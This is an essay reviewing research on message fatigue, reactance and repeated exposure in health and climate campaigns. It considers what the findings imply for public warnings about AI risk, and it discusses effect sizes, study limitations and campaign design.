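*Meta-Analytic Evidence That Message Fatigue is Associated With Unintended Persuasive Outcomes* (Keating and Skurka, 2024) pooled 18 studies with 24,236 participants. People who were more tired of a health message tended to have more beliefs that contradicted it and weaker intentions to follow it. The average correlation between fatigue and persuasion was r = −0.25.

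Squaring r gives the share of variance that two measures have in common. Here it is 0.0625, so differences in fatigue statistically account for about 6% of the differences in how far people were persuaded. If both measures follow bell curves, about 58 in every 100 people with above-average fatigue are less persuaded than average (1/2 + arcsin(0.25)/π), compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. The link is real, but fatigue is a poor predictor of any one person's opinion.

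The correlation also varied widely across studies, and the features that Keating and Skurka recorded mostly did not explain the variation. The correlation for a new subject such as AI may therefore not be −0.25.

Most research on message fatigue cannot show cause and effect. *No more messages* (2025) reviewed 35 studies of fatigue with health messages, including 16 surveys, 7 experiments and 5 sets of interviews. Thirteen of the 35 were about COVID-19, and people had many other reasons to be exhausted during the pandemic.

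### Two weeks of adverts did not tire people

Skurka and Keating also ran an experiment, reported in *How repeated exposure to persuasive messaging shapes message responses over time* (2024). For nearly two weeks, they varied people's daily exposure to adverts about distracted driving and compared them with people who saw unrelated messages. They collected 1,416 observations, counting responses rather than people.

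The adverts made people think more about the message and increased reactance, but they did not increase fatigue or change attitudes. Fatigue therefore does not seem to have caused the increase in reactance, which counts against the idea that messages provoke resistance mainly by tiring people out.

Skurka and Keating also checked whether responses changed as exposures accumulated. They looked for a steady change, a change that slowed down, and a rise followed by a fall, which two-factor theory predicts. They found a change only in anger, which grew steadily. In a campaign of a few weeks, annoying people is probably a bigger concern than boring them.

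Thomas did find that fatigue rose in only four days. Women received one text message a day about either breast cancer or HPV. Their average fatigue increased from 3.07 after the first message to 3.34 after the fourth, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and their intention to follow the advice fell from 5.17 to 4.97.

This is weaker evidence than the driving experiment, because Thomas had no comparison group that received no messages. Answering the same 17 questions about tiresome messages four days running could also be tiring in itself. Only 179 of the 636 women who enrolled completed enough surveys for the analysis. Before the first text, the larger group who took the opening survey had averaged about 3.2, so the women who stayed to the end were barely more tired than that group had been at the start. (The comparison is rough, since the most tired women may have been the first to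 quit.)

Thomas's reactance scores fell over the first three messages and rose slightly after the fourth. The scores are weak evidence of how people reacted to the messages, because the statements used to measure reactance describe a general temperament, such as a habit of resisting other people's influence.

### Does disagreement cause the fatigue?

The surveys and the driving experiment may conflict because people who already disagree with a message are more likely to call it tiresome. Imagine that 200 people have each heard the same AI warning 20 times. Half rejected it from the start and half accepted it. Sixty of those who reject it and 35 of those who accept it say they are sick of hearing it. In a survey, 63% of the tired people would reject the warning, compared with 38% of the others. Fatigue would correlate with acceptance at r = −0.25, the same figure as in the meta-analysis, even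 though hearing the warning had not changed anyone's mind.

Some of the questionnaire's statements make this more likely. One is that the importance of knowing one's breast cancer status is "overtaught". A person who thought the danger from AI was imaginary would presumably agree with a similar statement about AI risk after hearing about it twice.

There is good evidence that something other than the number of messages affects fatigue. *A Profile of Individuals with Anti-tobacco Message Fatigue* (So and Popova, 2018) surveyed 1,838 American smokers and nonsmokers. According to Thomas's summary, smokers were more tired of anti-tobacco messages than nonsmokers, even when the number of messages was the same. *No more messages* reports a similar pattern for alcohol. People seem to tire faster of messages that tell them to stop something they do.

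In Thomas's study, fatigue and intention correlated at −0.33 on the first day, after a single text, so the later texts cannot have created that link. It may have come from years of earlier messages or, equally, from what the women already thought of the advice.

Li and Shen (2026), in *On the Impact of Chronic Message Fatigue on Informational and Behavioral Outcomes*, surveyed 601 American adults about vaccine messages and reached 305 of them a second time. In each round, people who were more tired of the messages had weaker intentions to protect themselves. But people who had seen more messages by the first round were less tired in the second, the opposite of what one would expect if messages wear people down. Those who had intended to look for more information were also less tired later. A simple explanation is that interested people seek out messages and enjoy them more. However, the study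 lost about half its participants between rounds, and within the second round, those who had seen more messages by then were more tired.

The largest body of data comes from the pandemic. In *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale*, Lilleholt, Zettler and colleagues (2023) analysed 34,582 survey responses from Denmark and Germany. They measured a broader kind of fatigue, with the precautions as well as the news. Low trust in institutions was one of its strongest correlates.

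They also followed a panel of Danes over time. People who were generally more tired than others kept themselves much less informed about the pandemic (a coefficient of −0.47), but when the same person was more tired than usual, the drop was only −0.06. For hygiene, the figures were −0.15 and −0.04. If fatigue itself explained most of the difference between people, their behaviour should change more as their own fatigue rises and falls. The pattern fits better with lasting differences between people, such as how far they trust the authorities.

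Lilleholt and colleagues then tried to change fatigue directly. They asked some Americans to write about things that had recently put them off following COVID-19 precautions, and others to write about ordinary events. Among the 1,584 people they analysed, the first group scored higher on fatigue (d = 0.18) and had weaker intentions to take precautions (d = 0.18).

This is the best evidence that fatigue can reduce willingness to act, but the effect on intentions looks too large to come from fatigue alone. If it did, each standard deviation of extra fatigue would have lowered intentions by a standard deviation. In the surveys, the same increase in fatigue went with a drop of about half a standard deviation at most, and usually much less. Writing down one's reasons for not wearing a mask probably weakens the intention to wear one even if it doesn't increase fatigue.

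### Short experiments and mixed scales

Two weeks may also be too short for fatigue to develop. Pandemic fatigue rose in both countries from October 2020 to March 2021 and had fallen by September, after the pandemic eased. If fatigue builds over months, Skurka and Keating could have missed it. Their participants had also presumably been hearing about phones and driving for years, so a few more adverts may have had little effect. Field campaigns are better for studying slow effects because they last for months or years.

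Fatigue fell after March 2021, and the same could happen with AI. People who are tired of the subject may be willing to listen again a few months later if there is less news about it.

The scale could also hide a change. Suppose repeated messages make people notice the repetition, as Wang found, but do not wear them out. If the nine statements about overexposure and redundancy rise by 0.4 points and the eight about exhaustion and boredom stay the same, the overall score rises by only 0.21 points, which a researcher could easily miss. Skurka and Keating concluded from further analysis that researchers need to separate the two dimensions.

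Despite the evidence that the scale measures one thing, an extra week of adverts could make people find the messages more redundant without making them find the messages more exhausting. People who find messages redundant may also tend to find them exhausting, just as tall people tend to be heavier, but a diet changes only a person's weight and not their height.

These explanations are compatible, and the available studies don't show how much each contributes. Prior disagreement has the most evidence behind it and probably accounts for a good part of the −0.25 correlation, so cutting the number of messages would win back fewer people than that figure suggests.

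### Commands make people angry

Anger grew with repetition in the driving experiment, and the wording of a message affects anger too. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) combined 146 effects from 33 studies. Language that threatened people's freedom raised anger (r = 0.21), negative thoughts (r = 0.17) and reactance overall (r = 0.20) compared with milder language. Describing the losses from failing to act, rather than the gains from acting, made no significant difference. On that evidence, a frightening forecast is not especially likely to provoke reactance unless it also orders people to do something.

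Anger in turn was associated with less persuasion (r = −0.23). Multiplying this by the link between a commanding tone and anger (0.21) gives a rough estimate of the tone's effect on persuasion through anger, a very small −0.05 or so. Even this may overstate the effect, because people who already disagree with a message are also more likely to be angered by it.

Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Words that trigger*, pooled 35 health studies with 10,658 participants, and their results were also broadly in line with reactance theory. The effects varied significantly between studies, partly with participants' age and gender. Controlling language should therefore do more harm with some audiences than others.

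Tone also affects fatigue. Seo and Jin (2024), in *Unintended Effects of Health and Risk Communication*, ran experiments with 301 and 350 people on messages promoting vaccination. They compared less controlling language with inoculation, which here meant warning people in advance that they might get tired of such messages. The less controlling language reduced fatigue more. This suggests that the fatigue people report depends on how messages are worded as well as on how many they have seen.

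Nearly all of this research concerns messages that tell people to change their own habits. Apart from calls for a halt, warnings about AI mostly ask companies and governments to act, so they may threaten the listener's freedom less than an anti-smoking advert does. Replies to these warnings can also provoke reactance when they give the listener a direct order, such as "Stop falling for the hype."

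## How much exposure have health campaigns needed, and when was it too much?

Health campaigns run for years and their organisers know how much advertising they bought, but the results do not show any one number of exposures that is enough or too much. An American anti-smoking campaign did better where it advertised more. An anti-drug campaign with about the same weekly presence on television had no detectable benefit and may have made some teenagers slightly more willing to try marijuana.

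### How evaluators count exposures

Advertisers measure a campaign's exposure in **gross rating points** (GRPs), which are the percentage of the audience that an advert reaches multiplied by the average number of times those people see it. If 80% of the adults in a city see an advert five times each, the campaign has 400 GRPs. Dividing by 100 gives the average number of exposures per adult, here four. This average doesn't show how exposures are distributed, because 20% of adults seeing the advert 20 times each would also make 400 GRPs.

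GRPs measure what people had the chance to see, whether or not they noticed it. Many evaluators therefore ask people which adverts they remember, but memory is unreliable. *A Validity Problem in Measuring Exposure to Mass Media Campaigns* (Brown, Bauman and Padgett, 1990) reports a survey of 574 adolescents in ten American cities. Anti-smoking campaigns had run in only six of the cities, but many adolescents in the other four also said they recognised the messages. They made this mistake less often when a message differed clearly from other anti-smoking adverts. Warnings about AI closely resemble each other, so someone who remembers hearing a particular one may well be remembering another.

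Recall also depends on how much a person cares about the subject. A teenager whose father has lung cancer may notice an anti-smoking advert that a classmate ignores. If people who remember more adverts are also more worried about smoking, the worry may have come first. The review of 35 fatigue studies identified exposure as a strong predictor of fatigue, but the same doubt applies to any of those studies that measured exposure by what people remembered.

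Recall can rise much more than advertising does. *Evaluation of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign* (Orwin, Cadell and colleagues, 2006) reported that 37% of American youths remembered seeing the campaign's television adverts at least weekly in 2000, and 74% in early 2004. The campaign's weekly gross rating points (GRPs) had grown by only about 18% across all media, and extra television advertising could not explain the whole increase in recall. Recall is still some evidence of exposure. Interviewers sometimes played a fake advert that had never aired, and people claimed to recognise the fakes much less often than the real ones.

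Exposure to online campaigns is even harder to measure. Curry points out that GRPs typically cover only television and radio, so online advertisers count impressions, the number of times an advert appears on a screen. In *Health Communication Campaign Performance During the HEALing Communities Study*, Lewis, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) counted 85.9 million impressions for campaigns about opioid addiction in four states. They could not estimate the size of the intended audiences, so the figure could mean a few views per person or hundreds. Nobody has a comparable count for AI warnings, which reach people through podcasts, news stories and conversation.

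### An anti-smoking campaign that gained from more advertising

In 2012 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention launched *Tips From Former Smokers*, a campaign about real people's illnesses from smoking. The amount of advertising varied between local television markets and over time. In *Association Between the Tips From Former Smokers Campaign and Smoking Cessation*, Murphy-Hoefer, Davis and colleagues (2020) used this variation to estimate the campaign's effect. They surveyed 9,653 smokers between 2012 and 2018, most of them several times, and compared each person's attempts to quit in the past three months with the campaign's gross rating points (GRPs), a measure of advertising exposure, in that person's area. The GRPs came from broadcasting data, so they did not depend on what the smokers remembered.

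The share of smokers who tried to quit in a three-month period was 32.5% with no advertising and 39.7% at 4,000 gross rating points (GRPs). The researchers derived the figures in between from a fitted curve based on the square root of the dose.

| GRPs in three months | Average exposures per person | Smokers who tried to quit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 32.5% |
| 400 | 4 | 34.7% |
| 1,200 (the campaign's average) | 12 | 36.4% |
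| 2,400 | 24 | 38.0% |
| 4,000 | 40 | 39.7% |

The first 12 exposures add 3.9 percentage points, and the next 28 add only 3.3. Trivia experiments found the same flattening for belief, though the outcome here is a behavior.

However, the curve cannot show wear-out, because a square root always rises with the dose. If quit attempts fell slightly at the highest doses, the fall would not appear in the model. The results show that more advertising helped on average, but not that 40 exposures worked better than 30.

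Davis, Murphy-Hoefer and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence of the Impact of the Tips From Former Smokers Campaign*, found the same link between advertising and quit attempts in a separate national survey. But only about 7% of the attempts that Murphy-Hoefer and colleagues credited to the campaign lasted six months. And according to *Cessation Outcomes Among Quitline Callers in Three States*, smokers who had already called a telephone helpline were no more likely to have quit seven months later if they lived in areas with more *Tips* advertising.

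### An anti-drug campaign that did not

Between 1998 and 2004, Congress gave more than $1.2 billion to the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign, according to the Government Accountability Office's report *ONDCP Media Campaign* (2006). The campaign aimed to stop young people from starting to use drugs, especially marijuana. It bought enough advertising for the average youth to see or hear roughly 2.5 adverts a week.

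Hornik and Jacobsohn (2009), in *The Best Laid Plans*, summarise an evaluation in which researchers interviewed young people up to four times over five years, starting with 8,117 of them. The researchers checked whether the number of adverts that nonusers of marijuana remembered in one round predicted their answers in the next. Of those who remembered fewer than four adverts a month, 82.3% later said they definitely would not use marijuana, compared with 78.4% of those who remembered 12 or more.

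*Effects of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on youths* (Hornik, Jacobsohn and colleagues, 2008) reported no effect in either direction in most of its analyses. In one pair of survey rounds, youths who remembered more adverts were slightly more likely to start using marijuana, but the association was barely statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.22.

A difference in weekly dose does not explain why the anti-drug campaign failed and *Tips* succeeded. About 35% of the anti-drug GRPs for youths came from television, or roughly 11 television exposures every three months, compared with an average of 12 for *Tips*. The teenagers' total exposure was higher, though, because the anti-drug adverts ran almost without a break for nearly five years, while *Tips* was off the air for much of each year.

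Boredom is not a good explanation either, because it should have lowered teenagers' ratings of the adverts. Their average rating instead rose from 0.73 in 2000 to 0.83 in 2004, on a scale from −2 to +2.

A more likely reason is that the adverts told most of their audience nothing new. In 2000, two-thirds of youths had received drug education at school within the past year, and most nonusers already intended to stay away from marijuana. By contrast, the smokers who saw *Tips* were still smoking, and many wanted to stop. The anti-drug adverts may also have implied that drug use was common. Orwin and colleagues found that youths who remembered more adverts went on to think that more of their peers used marijuana, and they had weaker anti-drug norms. Repeated warnings that every AI company is racing could make racing look normal in the same way, though this is speculation.

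The evidence of harm is weaker because it relies on recalled exposure. Teenagers who are curious about marijuana may pay more attention to adverts about it and may also be more likely to try it later. The evaluators adjusted for earlier attitudes and compared youths who were similarly likely to see the adverts, which reduces this problem but cannot remove it.

The White House drug office, which ran the campaign, argued that the study was ill suited to measuring its impact. GAO disagreed and called the evidence credible. Scheier (2010) reanalysed the same survey and reached different conclusions from the official ones. EUDA's *Perspectives on drugs*, a review by the European Union's drugs agency, included five non-randomised studies of anti-drug campaigns, and the official study of this campaign was the only one to report an unwanted effect. We can be fairly confident that the campaign did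 not reduce drug use, but much less confident that it increased it.

### COVID-19 and the problem of what people were tired of

During the pandemic, researchers could track how fatigue developed across whole populations. Lilleholt and colleagues found that adjusting for cases, deaths and the strictness of the rules made little difference to how fatigue rose and fell in Denmark and Germany, so fatigue was not simply a reaction to conditions at the time.

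Three of the six statements on their scale are about information, such as "I am sick of hearing about COVID-19", and the other three are about the effort of following precautions. Other evidence suggests that the precautions contributed a good deal to people's fatigue. Jørgensen and colleagues surveyed people in seven European countries and the United States in 2020 and 2021. According to *The role of collectivism, liberty, COVID fatigue, and fatalism in public support*, they found that fatigue rose over time, when policies were stricter, and when the pandemic became less severe.

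Fatigue also varied with what people feared. Those who worried more about consequences such as a recession or losing a relative were more tired, while those who saw the virus itself as a close and serious danger were less tired. This suggests that someone can be frightened without being tired of warnings, although such surveys cannot show which feeling came first. The same limitation applies to *Understanding COVID-19 Message Fatigue and Reactance in a Post-Crisis Context* (Mantel, 2025), a survey of 348 American adults. Those who were more tired of COVID-19 messages reported more reactance, and those with more reactance had weaker intentions to take precautions.

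There is a good record of when people were tired during the pandemic, but no estimate of how many messages it took to tire them, because nobody counted the messages each person received. Pandemic fatigue was also partly tiredness with information and partly tiredness with restrictions, such as wearing masks and cancelling weddings. AI warnings come with no such restrictions, so only the tiredness with information has an obvious counterpart for AI.

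### The same messages, different audiences

*‘Cough and sneeze into your elbow’* (van der Heijden, Vos and colleagues, 2026) tested posters and screen messages at four Dutch universities and colleges in late 2023. The messages told people to cough into their elbow or stay at home when ill. Afterwards, 1,098 students and staff said how often they had seen the messages and rated their intention to comply from 1 to 5.

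The number of exposures people remembered made no significant difference to their average intentions or reported compliance. But men and women seemed to respond differently. Women who remembered five or more exposures had stronger intentions than women who remembered none (3.86 against 3.53). Men's intentions were strongest after one or two exposures (3.69) and weakest after five or more (3.03). Van der Heijden and colleagues suggest that men may be more prone to reactance.

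Chance could also explain the difference. The researchers examined at least ten characteristics, from age to trust in government, and eight outcomes. In 80 tests, about four significant results would be expected by chance, and they reported three. Only about 30 men remembered five or more exposures, if men were as common in that group as in the whole sample. The study is a reason for future work to check whether groups respond differently to repetition, but it is not good evidence that five posters are too many for men.

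Taiwan's government runs the same dengue campaign nationwide all year, but almost all locally acquired cases occur in the south. *Tailoring dengue health communication* surveyed 466 adults in the south and 348 elsewhere. An average of 54% of southerners agreed with or were neutral about statements on hearing too many similar messages, compared with 44% of the others. For statements about exhaustion and boredom, the figures were about 43% and 33%.

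The researchers suggest that southerners had become used to the danger and so found the warnings more repetitive. But only the government's messages were the same for both groups. People in the south also learn about dengue from neighbours and their own experience, so their total exposure was surely higher. The researchers recruited participants through their own social media networks, and the southerners were older and less educated on average. They did not adjust for these differences when they compared the regions, although less educated people in both regions reported more of at least one kind of fatigue.

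The dengue survey is still a useful warning about national averages. A software engineer in San Francisco probably hears about AI risk at work, at parties and online, so an advert that is new to a farmer in Nebraska could be the engineer's tenth reminder of the week.

### What campaigns do to prevent wear-out

The most obvious remedy is to keep changing the adverts, and the anti-drug campaign did so often. Adverts that taught young people how to refuse drugs made up 41% of its television and radio GRPs for youths in its first months, 3% in late 2000 and 52% in early 2001. In October 2002 the campaign switched to the harms of marijuana and began testing every television advert on an audience before broadcasting it. These changes may be why teenagers kept rating the adverts well, but they did not make the campaign work.

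Adverts can also vary by place. In the opioid campaigns that Lewis and colleagues studied, adverts with local faces got more clicks per impression than adverts with stock photographs. Clicks measure attention at one moment, so the result does not show that local faces delay fatigue.

The evidence for spacing is weaker than its popularity suggests. *Tips* ran for three months in 2012 and then stopped for more than eight months, and people kept responding to it in later years. But Murphy-Hoefer and colleagues did not compare this schedule with continuous advertising, so the breaks may not explain the continued response. In the text-message experiment with trivia, spacing the repeats made no detectable difference to belief. Breaks may still reduce boredom, which that experiment was not designed to test.

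There is better evidence for giving people something to do. Some *Tips* adverts ended with the number of a free helpline. Davis, Alexander and colleagues (2015), in *The Dose–Response Relationship Between Tobacco Education Advertising and Calls to Quitlines*, found that every extra 100 weekly GRPs for these adverts was associated with 89 more calls a week in a typical area code. The anti-drug campaign had its best results with parents, whom it asked to talk to their children and spend time with them. Orwin and colleagues found favourable effects on four of the five outcomes they measured for parents, although the children's behaviour did not improve as a result.

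However, the action has to be easy. In the Dutch study, the odds that people followed the advice to stay at home when ill were 83.5% lower than the odds that they coughed into their elbow. An easy action helps a campaign get results, but those results do not prove that people are less tired of its adverts.

Less controlling language probably helps too, since it reduced fatigue in the earlier experiments on vaccination messages. After the anti-drug campaign's poor results, its organisers relaunched it as "Above the Influence", which presented refusing drugs as a form of independence. Drug Policy Facts, a reference website, quotes an evaluation by Slater and colleagues in which young people who reported seeing more of the new campaign were less likely to start using marijuana. The evidence that the old campaign did harm also relied on self-reported exposure, so both findings are open to similar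 doubts.

Mood might also matter. In one of the 35 studies in the fatigue review, hope and pride were associated with less fatigue and sadness with more, while fear had no significant association. This single correlational result is not enough to justify redesigning a campaign around hope. The strategies the reviewers list, such as better timing and personalised messages, are mostly recommendations by researchers.

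### A smoker can quit, but what can Ruth do?

Quit attempts are a sensible measure of an anti-smoking campaign because a smoker who finds the adverts convincing can try to quit that evening and will get most of the benefit. Ruth, listening to her weekly podcast, has no equivalent action. She can write to her representative, vote for a candidate who cares about the issue or join a protest, but each of these takes time and is very unlikely to change the outcome on its own.

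Ruth's behaviour is a poor measure of how well AI warnings work. If she does nothing, she may be unconvinced or sick of the subject, or she may be fully convinced and see no point in writing letters. Whether she still uses a chatbot is no better a measure, because she could reasonably think that today's chatbots are harmless and that much more powerful systems would not be.

Support for particular policies and how important people think the issue is are better measures, as long as researchers ask about fatigue separately. Behaviour becomes more informative when a campaign asks for one easy action. For example, a campaign could randomly assign 60 cities to receive 0, 400, 1,200 or 4,000 GRPs of television advertising about AI risk over three months. Each advert would end with a number that connects callers to their representative's office. The researchers would count calls from every city,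 including those with no adverts, and survey residents about belief and fatigue. Random assignment would make this a stronger test than the *Tips* study, and the measure of dose would not rely on anyone's memory.

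## What have repeated climate warnings done to belief, fear and willingness to act?

Researchers have run smaller versions of that experiment on climate change, which resembles AI risk more closely than smoking or drugs do. In both cases, experts warn of mostly future harm, and preventing it depends more on governments and companies than on the people who hear the warning. Climate warnings have also met organised opposition. *Disinformation as an obstructionist strategy in climate change mitigation*, a research review, reports that political ideology strongly predicts people's views on the climate, though not all conservatives are sceptics. In a 2021 Pew survey cited by The Journalist's Resource, addressing climate change was a top concern for 49% of Democrats and Democratic leaners, but only 10% of Republicans and Republican leaners.

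The comparison between climate change and AI has limits. Climate scientists can point to rising temperatures and to floods that have already happened, while an AI catastrophe is still a forecast. Oil companies spent decades casting doubt on climate warnings, but the heads of AI companies have issued some of the best-known warnings about AI. Americans have also had decades to divide along party lines over climate change, so more of them have probably made up their minds about it than about AI. That difference matters because people's existing views strongly affect how they respond to warnings.

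### A week of alarming headlines

*Fanning the flames or burning out?* (Skurka, Myrick and Yang, 2023) reports two experiments in which people read threatening climate news several days in a row. In the first, participants read a different story on each of three days, and their fear did not fade. They rated the issue as very important throughout, so their ratings had little room to rise. The effect on hope is less clear. Myrick says in Penn State's *Doom-and-gloom climate news may scare but also encourage audiences* that the three days of stories were associated with less hope, but the paper's abstract calls the effect inconsistent.

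The second experiment lasted seven days and showed participants only headlines, presented as Twitter posts. Prince George Citizen's *Does 'doom-and-gloom' climate news motivate or paralyze you?* describes one of them. The high-threat version warned that summers could become "too hot for humans", above a picture of a melting, smoking Earth. The low-threat version said summers could be warmer than usual for many, with an ordinary picture of the planet.

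Fear and intentions to act rose at first, then levelled off at around six exposures. Salience and personal efficacy (the belief that one can make a difference) rose steadily all week. All the effects were small.

The rise in efficacy surprised Skurka, who had expected bad news without solutions to make people feel helpless. He suggests that people cope with a threat by convincing themselves they have some control over it. Myrick attributes the rise in salience to agenda-setting, in which people come to see an issue as important when the news covers it often.

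The more threatening headlines evoked more fear, and people were generally more willing to share them. But responses changed over the week in the same way in both groups. As an invented example, fear might rise from 5 to 5.5 among people who read the mild headlines and from 6 to 6.5 among people who read the severe ones. Skurka thinks any mention of climate change in the news brings back the feelings people already have about it. If the same is true of AI, toning down a warning would make it less frightening on any given day but would not alter how people's responses change with repetition.

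Fear levelled off at six exposures, but the experiment stopped at seven, so it is hard to tell whether fear would have stayed level for months or soon fallen, as Ruth's did between June and December. Both groups also read climate headlines every day, so comparing them does not show the effect of a week without them. Answering daily questions about climate change might itself make the subject seem more important.

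The participants in both experiments were mostly young, female and already concerned about the climate, so the results may not apply to other people.

### Repetition helped with some people and hurt with others

So and Song (2023), in *Two faces of message repetition*, repeatedly exposed 845 people to messages about mitigating climate change, using five different messages in all, and examined whether the effect depended on audience favourability. Repetition made the messages easier to process, less tiring and more persuasive for favourable people, and had the opposite effects on unfavourable people.

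This result comes from a statistical method called **moderated mediation**. In mediation, one thing affects another through a step in between, as when repetition changes fatigue and fatigue then changes support for a policy. Researchers estimate each link and multiply the two estimates. The mediation is moderated if either link differs between kinds of people. The invented figures below show the calculation for one extra exposure.

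| Step | Favourable people | Unfavourable people |
|---|---|---|
| Change in fluency | +0.20 | −0.10 |
| Change in support per point of fluency | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| **Effect through fluency** | **+0.10** | **−0.05** |
| Change in fatigue | −0.10 | +0.30 |
| Change in support per point of fatigue | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| **Effect through fatigue** | **+0.03** | **−0.09** |
| **Total effect on support** | **+0.13** | **−0.14** |

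If there were equal numbers of each kind of person, the average effect would be almost exactly zero. This is the third pattern described at the start, in which the audience splits.

A message can become harder to read with repetition, probably because people who disagree with it stop to argue with it. Earlier research has found that people read arguments against their own beliefs more slowly and think of more objections to them. Repetition does not always increase fluency or fatigue.

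The result also supports the suspicion that disagreement is one cause of message fatigue, because the same messages tired people who disliked what they advocated and had the opposite effect on people who liked it.

The evidence for the second link in each chain is weaker than the evidence for the first. So and Song could control how often people saw the messages, but they could not assign anyone a level of fatigue. People who grew tired may have become less supportive for some other reason, such as having thought of a good objection. Experimenters cannot assign favourability either, and people's attitudes to scientific authority probably vary with party and education. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health advises campaigners to keep repeating a message to people who agree with it, so that they act, and to find a different strategy for everyone else.

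### Sceptical claims gain from repetition too

So and Song's result seems to conflict with a study of the illusory truth effect in which people came to believe claims that went against their own views. In *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024) recruited Americans online for two experiments. After removing people who had looked up answers or failed a bot check, they had 52 and 120 participants. More than 90% of the combined sample accepted that humans are changing the climate.

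The researchers showed participants claims for eight seconds each and introduced them as trivia. Some matched the views of climate scientists, some matched those of climate sceptics, and the rest were about the weather. After 15 minutes of other tasks, participants rated these claims and new ones on a six-point scale. The averages below are for participants who endorsed climate science, and higher numbers mean a claim seemed truer.

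| Experiment and type of claim | New claims | Repeated claims | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (47 people), scientist-aligned | 3.57 | 4.32 | 0.75 |
| First, sceptic-aligned | 2.88 | 3.37 | 0.49 |
| Second (110 people), scientist-aligned | 3.70 | 4.56 | 0.86 |
| Second, sceptic-aligned | 3.18 | 3.78 | 0.60 |

Reading the sceptics' claims once before made them seem truer to people who disagreed with the sceptics. In the second experiment, this earlier reading moved the average rating from slightly false to slightly true, crossing the scale's midpoint of 3.5. The effect also held when the researchers used participants' own judgements to classify claims as sceptical.

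At least 12 of the 110 people labelled endorsers in the second experiment must have been classed as doubtful or dismissive by another questionnaire about climate change, so the label was imprecise. But repetition also raised the average rating of sceptical claims among the 36 people whom that questionnaire classed as "Alarmed", the most concerned category, from 2.97 to 3.50.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that repetition helps welcome and unwelcome claims to a similar extent, but the experiments were too small to establish that. The welcome, scientist-aligned claims gained more in both experiments. The difference was not statistically significant, but its 95% interval in the first experiment ran from −0.17 to 0.67 points, so welcome claims could easily have a real advantage. Half the sceptic-aligned claims in that experiment were true, so participants who believed them more were not always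 mistaken.

The findings mostly don't conflict with So and Song's, because the two teams asked people to do different things. Jiang and colleagues asked people whether a single sentence was true after one earlier reading, in a mixed list that did not seem to be arguing for anything. So and Song measured whether messages that advocated something persuaded people. An opponent who sees a sentence for eight seconds has little time to object and little reason to feel under pressure. Jiang and colleagues suspect that a more confrontational presentation would have produced more resistance.

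Both effects could therefore occur in the same person. Someone who thinks the danger from AI is overblown might find "AI could cause human extinction" slightly truer each time they see it in a headline, yet become less willing to support a halt with each long article that demands one. The reverse could happen to someone who is worried about AI and keeps encountering the claim that it is all hype. In the microcredit interview, repetition similarly made the claim more believable and the speaker less trusted.

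No experiment described here tests this directly. Jiang and colleagues had too few climate sceptics to find out whether repeating scientists' claims would work on them. A proper test would show believers and sceptics short claims and long messages from both sides, and vary how often each person saw them.

### Does a new worry push out an old one?

The **finite pool of worry** is the idea that people have a limited capacity for worry, so when one threat worries them more, others worry them less. It could explain why concern about an issue fades, even among sympathetic listeners, while the warnings continue. Earlier research found that the 2008 recession displaced concern about climate change.

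COVID-19 allowed a much better test, because a major new worry arrived suddenly while the climate problem stayed the same. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. Answers to the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale (d = 0.09). People became very slightly more likely to agree that climate change is real and caused by humans.

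The second survey took place after three months of lockdown. Even so, 55% called climate change a bigger threat to the future of the world than COVID-19, and 33% said the opposite. Respondents were almost evenly split on which was the bigger threat to the future of the UK.

Studies from elsewhere in Europe have had similar results. *Moral bandwidth and environmental concerns during a public health crisis* (Berazneva, Graeber and colleagues, 2024) compared people who answered a long-running German survey just before Chancellor Angela Merkel's televised address about COVID-19 on 18 March 2020 with people who answered it just after. The two groups should have been much alike, except that the second had more reason to fear the virus. The study found no evidence that the new fear crowded out concern about the environment.

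In *Climate change worry in the times of the COVID-19 pandemic*, Stefkovics, Ágoston and colleagues (2024) found that people in 28 European countries who feared COVID-19 more were also more concerned about the climate. This contradicts the simplest version of the finite pool of worry hypothesis, but some people are more anxious than others and would score higher on both. The German comparison is better evidence, because people interviewed before a speech should not differ in temperament from people interviewed after it.

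The evidence is mixed. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of young people's mental health, cites research in which worry about the climate fell during the pandemic, and other research in which it fell during armed conflicts. The British survey measured how real and serious people thought climate change was, which is not quite the same as how much they worried about it.

Separating worry from attention may help explain the mixed findings. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry*, treat a finite pool of attention as a separate hypothesis. Evensen and colleagues found a similar pattern in about 124 million British tweets. The share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020, but people did not come to see climate change as less important.

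Natasha Lennard's complaint that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms is mainly about attention. People can worry about both extinction and a new data centre, but television time spent on extinction can't also be spent on the data centre.

The importance people attach to climate change can fall substantially over several years. In a survey of young people in Germany reported by Clean Energy Wire, the share calling climate change "very important" fell from 59% in 2021 to 42% in 2025. Young people may have grown tired of the subject, war and rising prices may have displaced it, or the protests that once kept it in the news may have shrunk. The survey does not show which of these explanations accounts for the drop.

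Evensen and colleagues asked people whether they had heard about the school climate strikes, the Extinction Rebellion protests, wildfires in Australia and other climate news of the past year. Having heard about any one of these did not predict a change in how serious people thought climate change was. This is discouraging for campaigners, because beliefs that stayed stable through a pandemic may also be hard to strengthen with more news.

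### How long persuasion lasts

If beliefs about an issue are that stable, the effect of any one message will probably fade. *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage* (2022) reports a four-wave experiment with 2,898 Americans in the final wave. Reading science coverage of climate change made people's beliefs more accurate and increased their support for government action, including among Republicans. Both effects faded over time. Sceptical opinion pieces also weakened them, but news about the parties' disagreements over climate change did not. This suggests that a column arguing that the danger from AI is imaginary could undo more of a warning's effect than a report that politicians disagree about it.

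*Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* tested whether repetition slows the decay of a message's effect. Its 2,588 participants received either one persuasive message about climate change or three, spaced two days or a week apart. On the day of the last message, three messages had persuaded people no more than one had. But a week later, by the researchers' measure of durability, 83% of the effect of three messages remained, compared with 32% of the effect of one.

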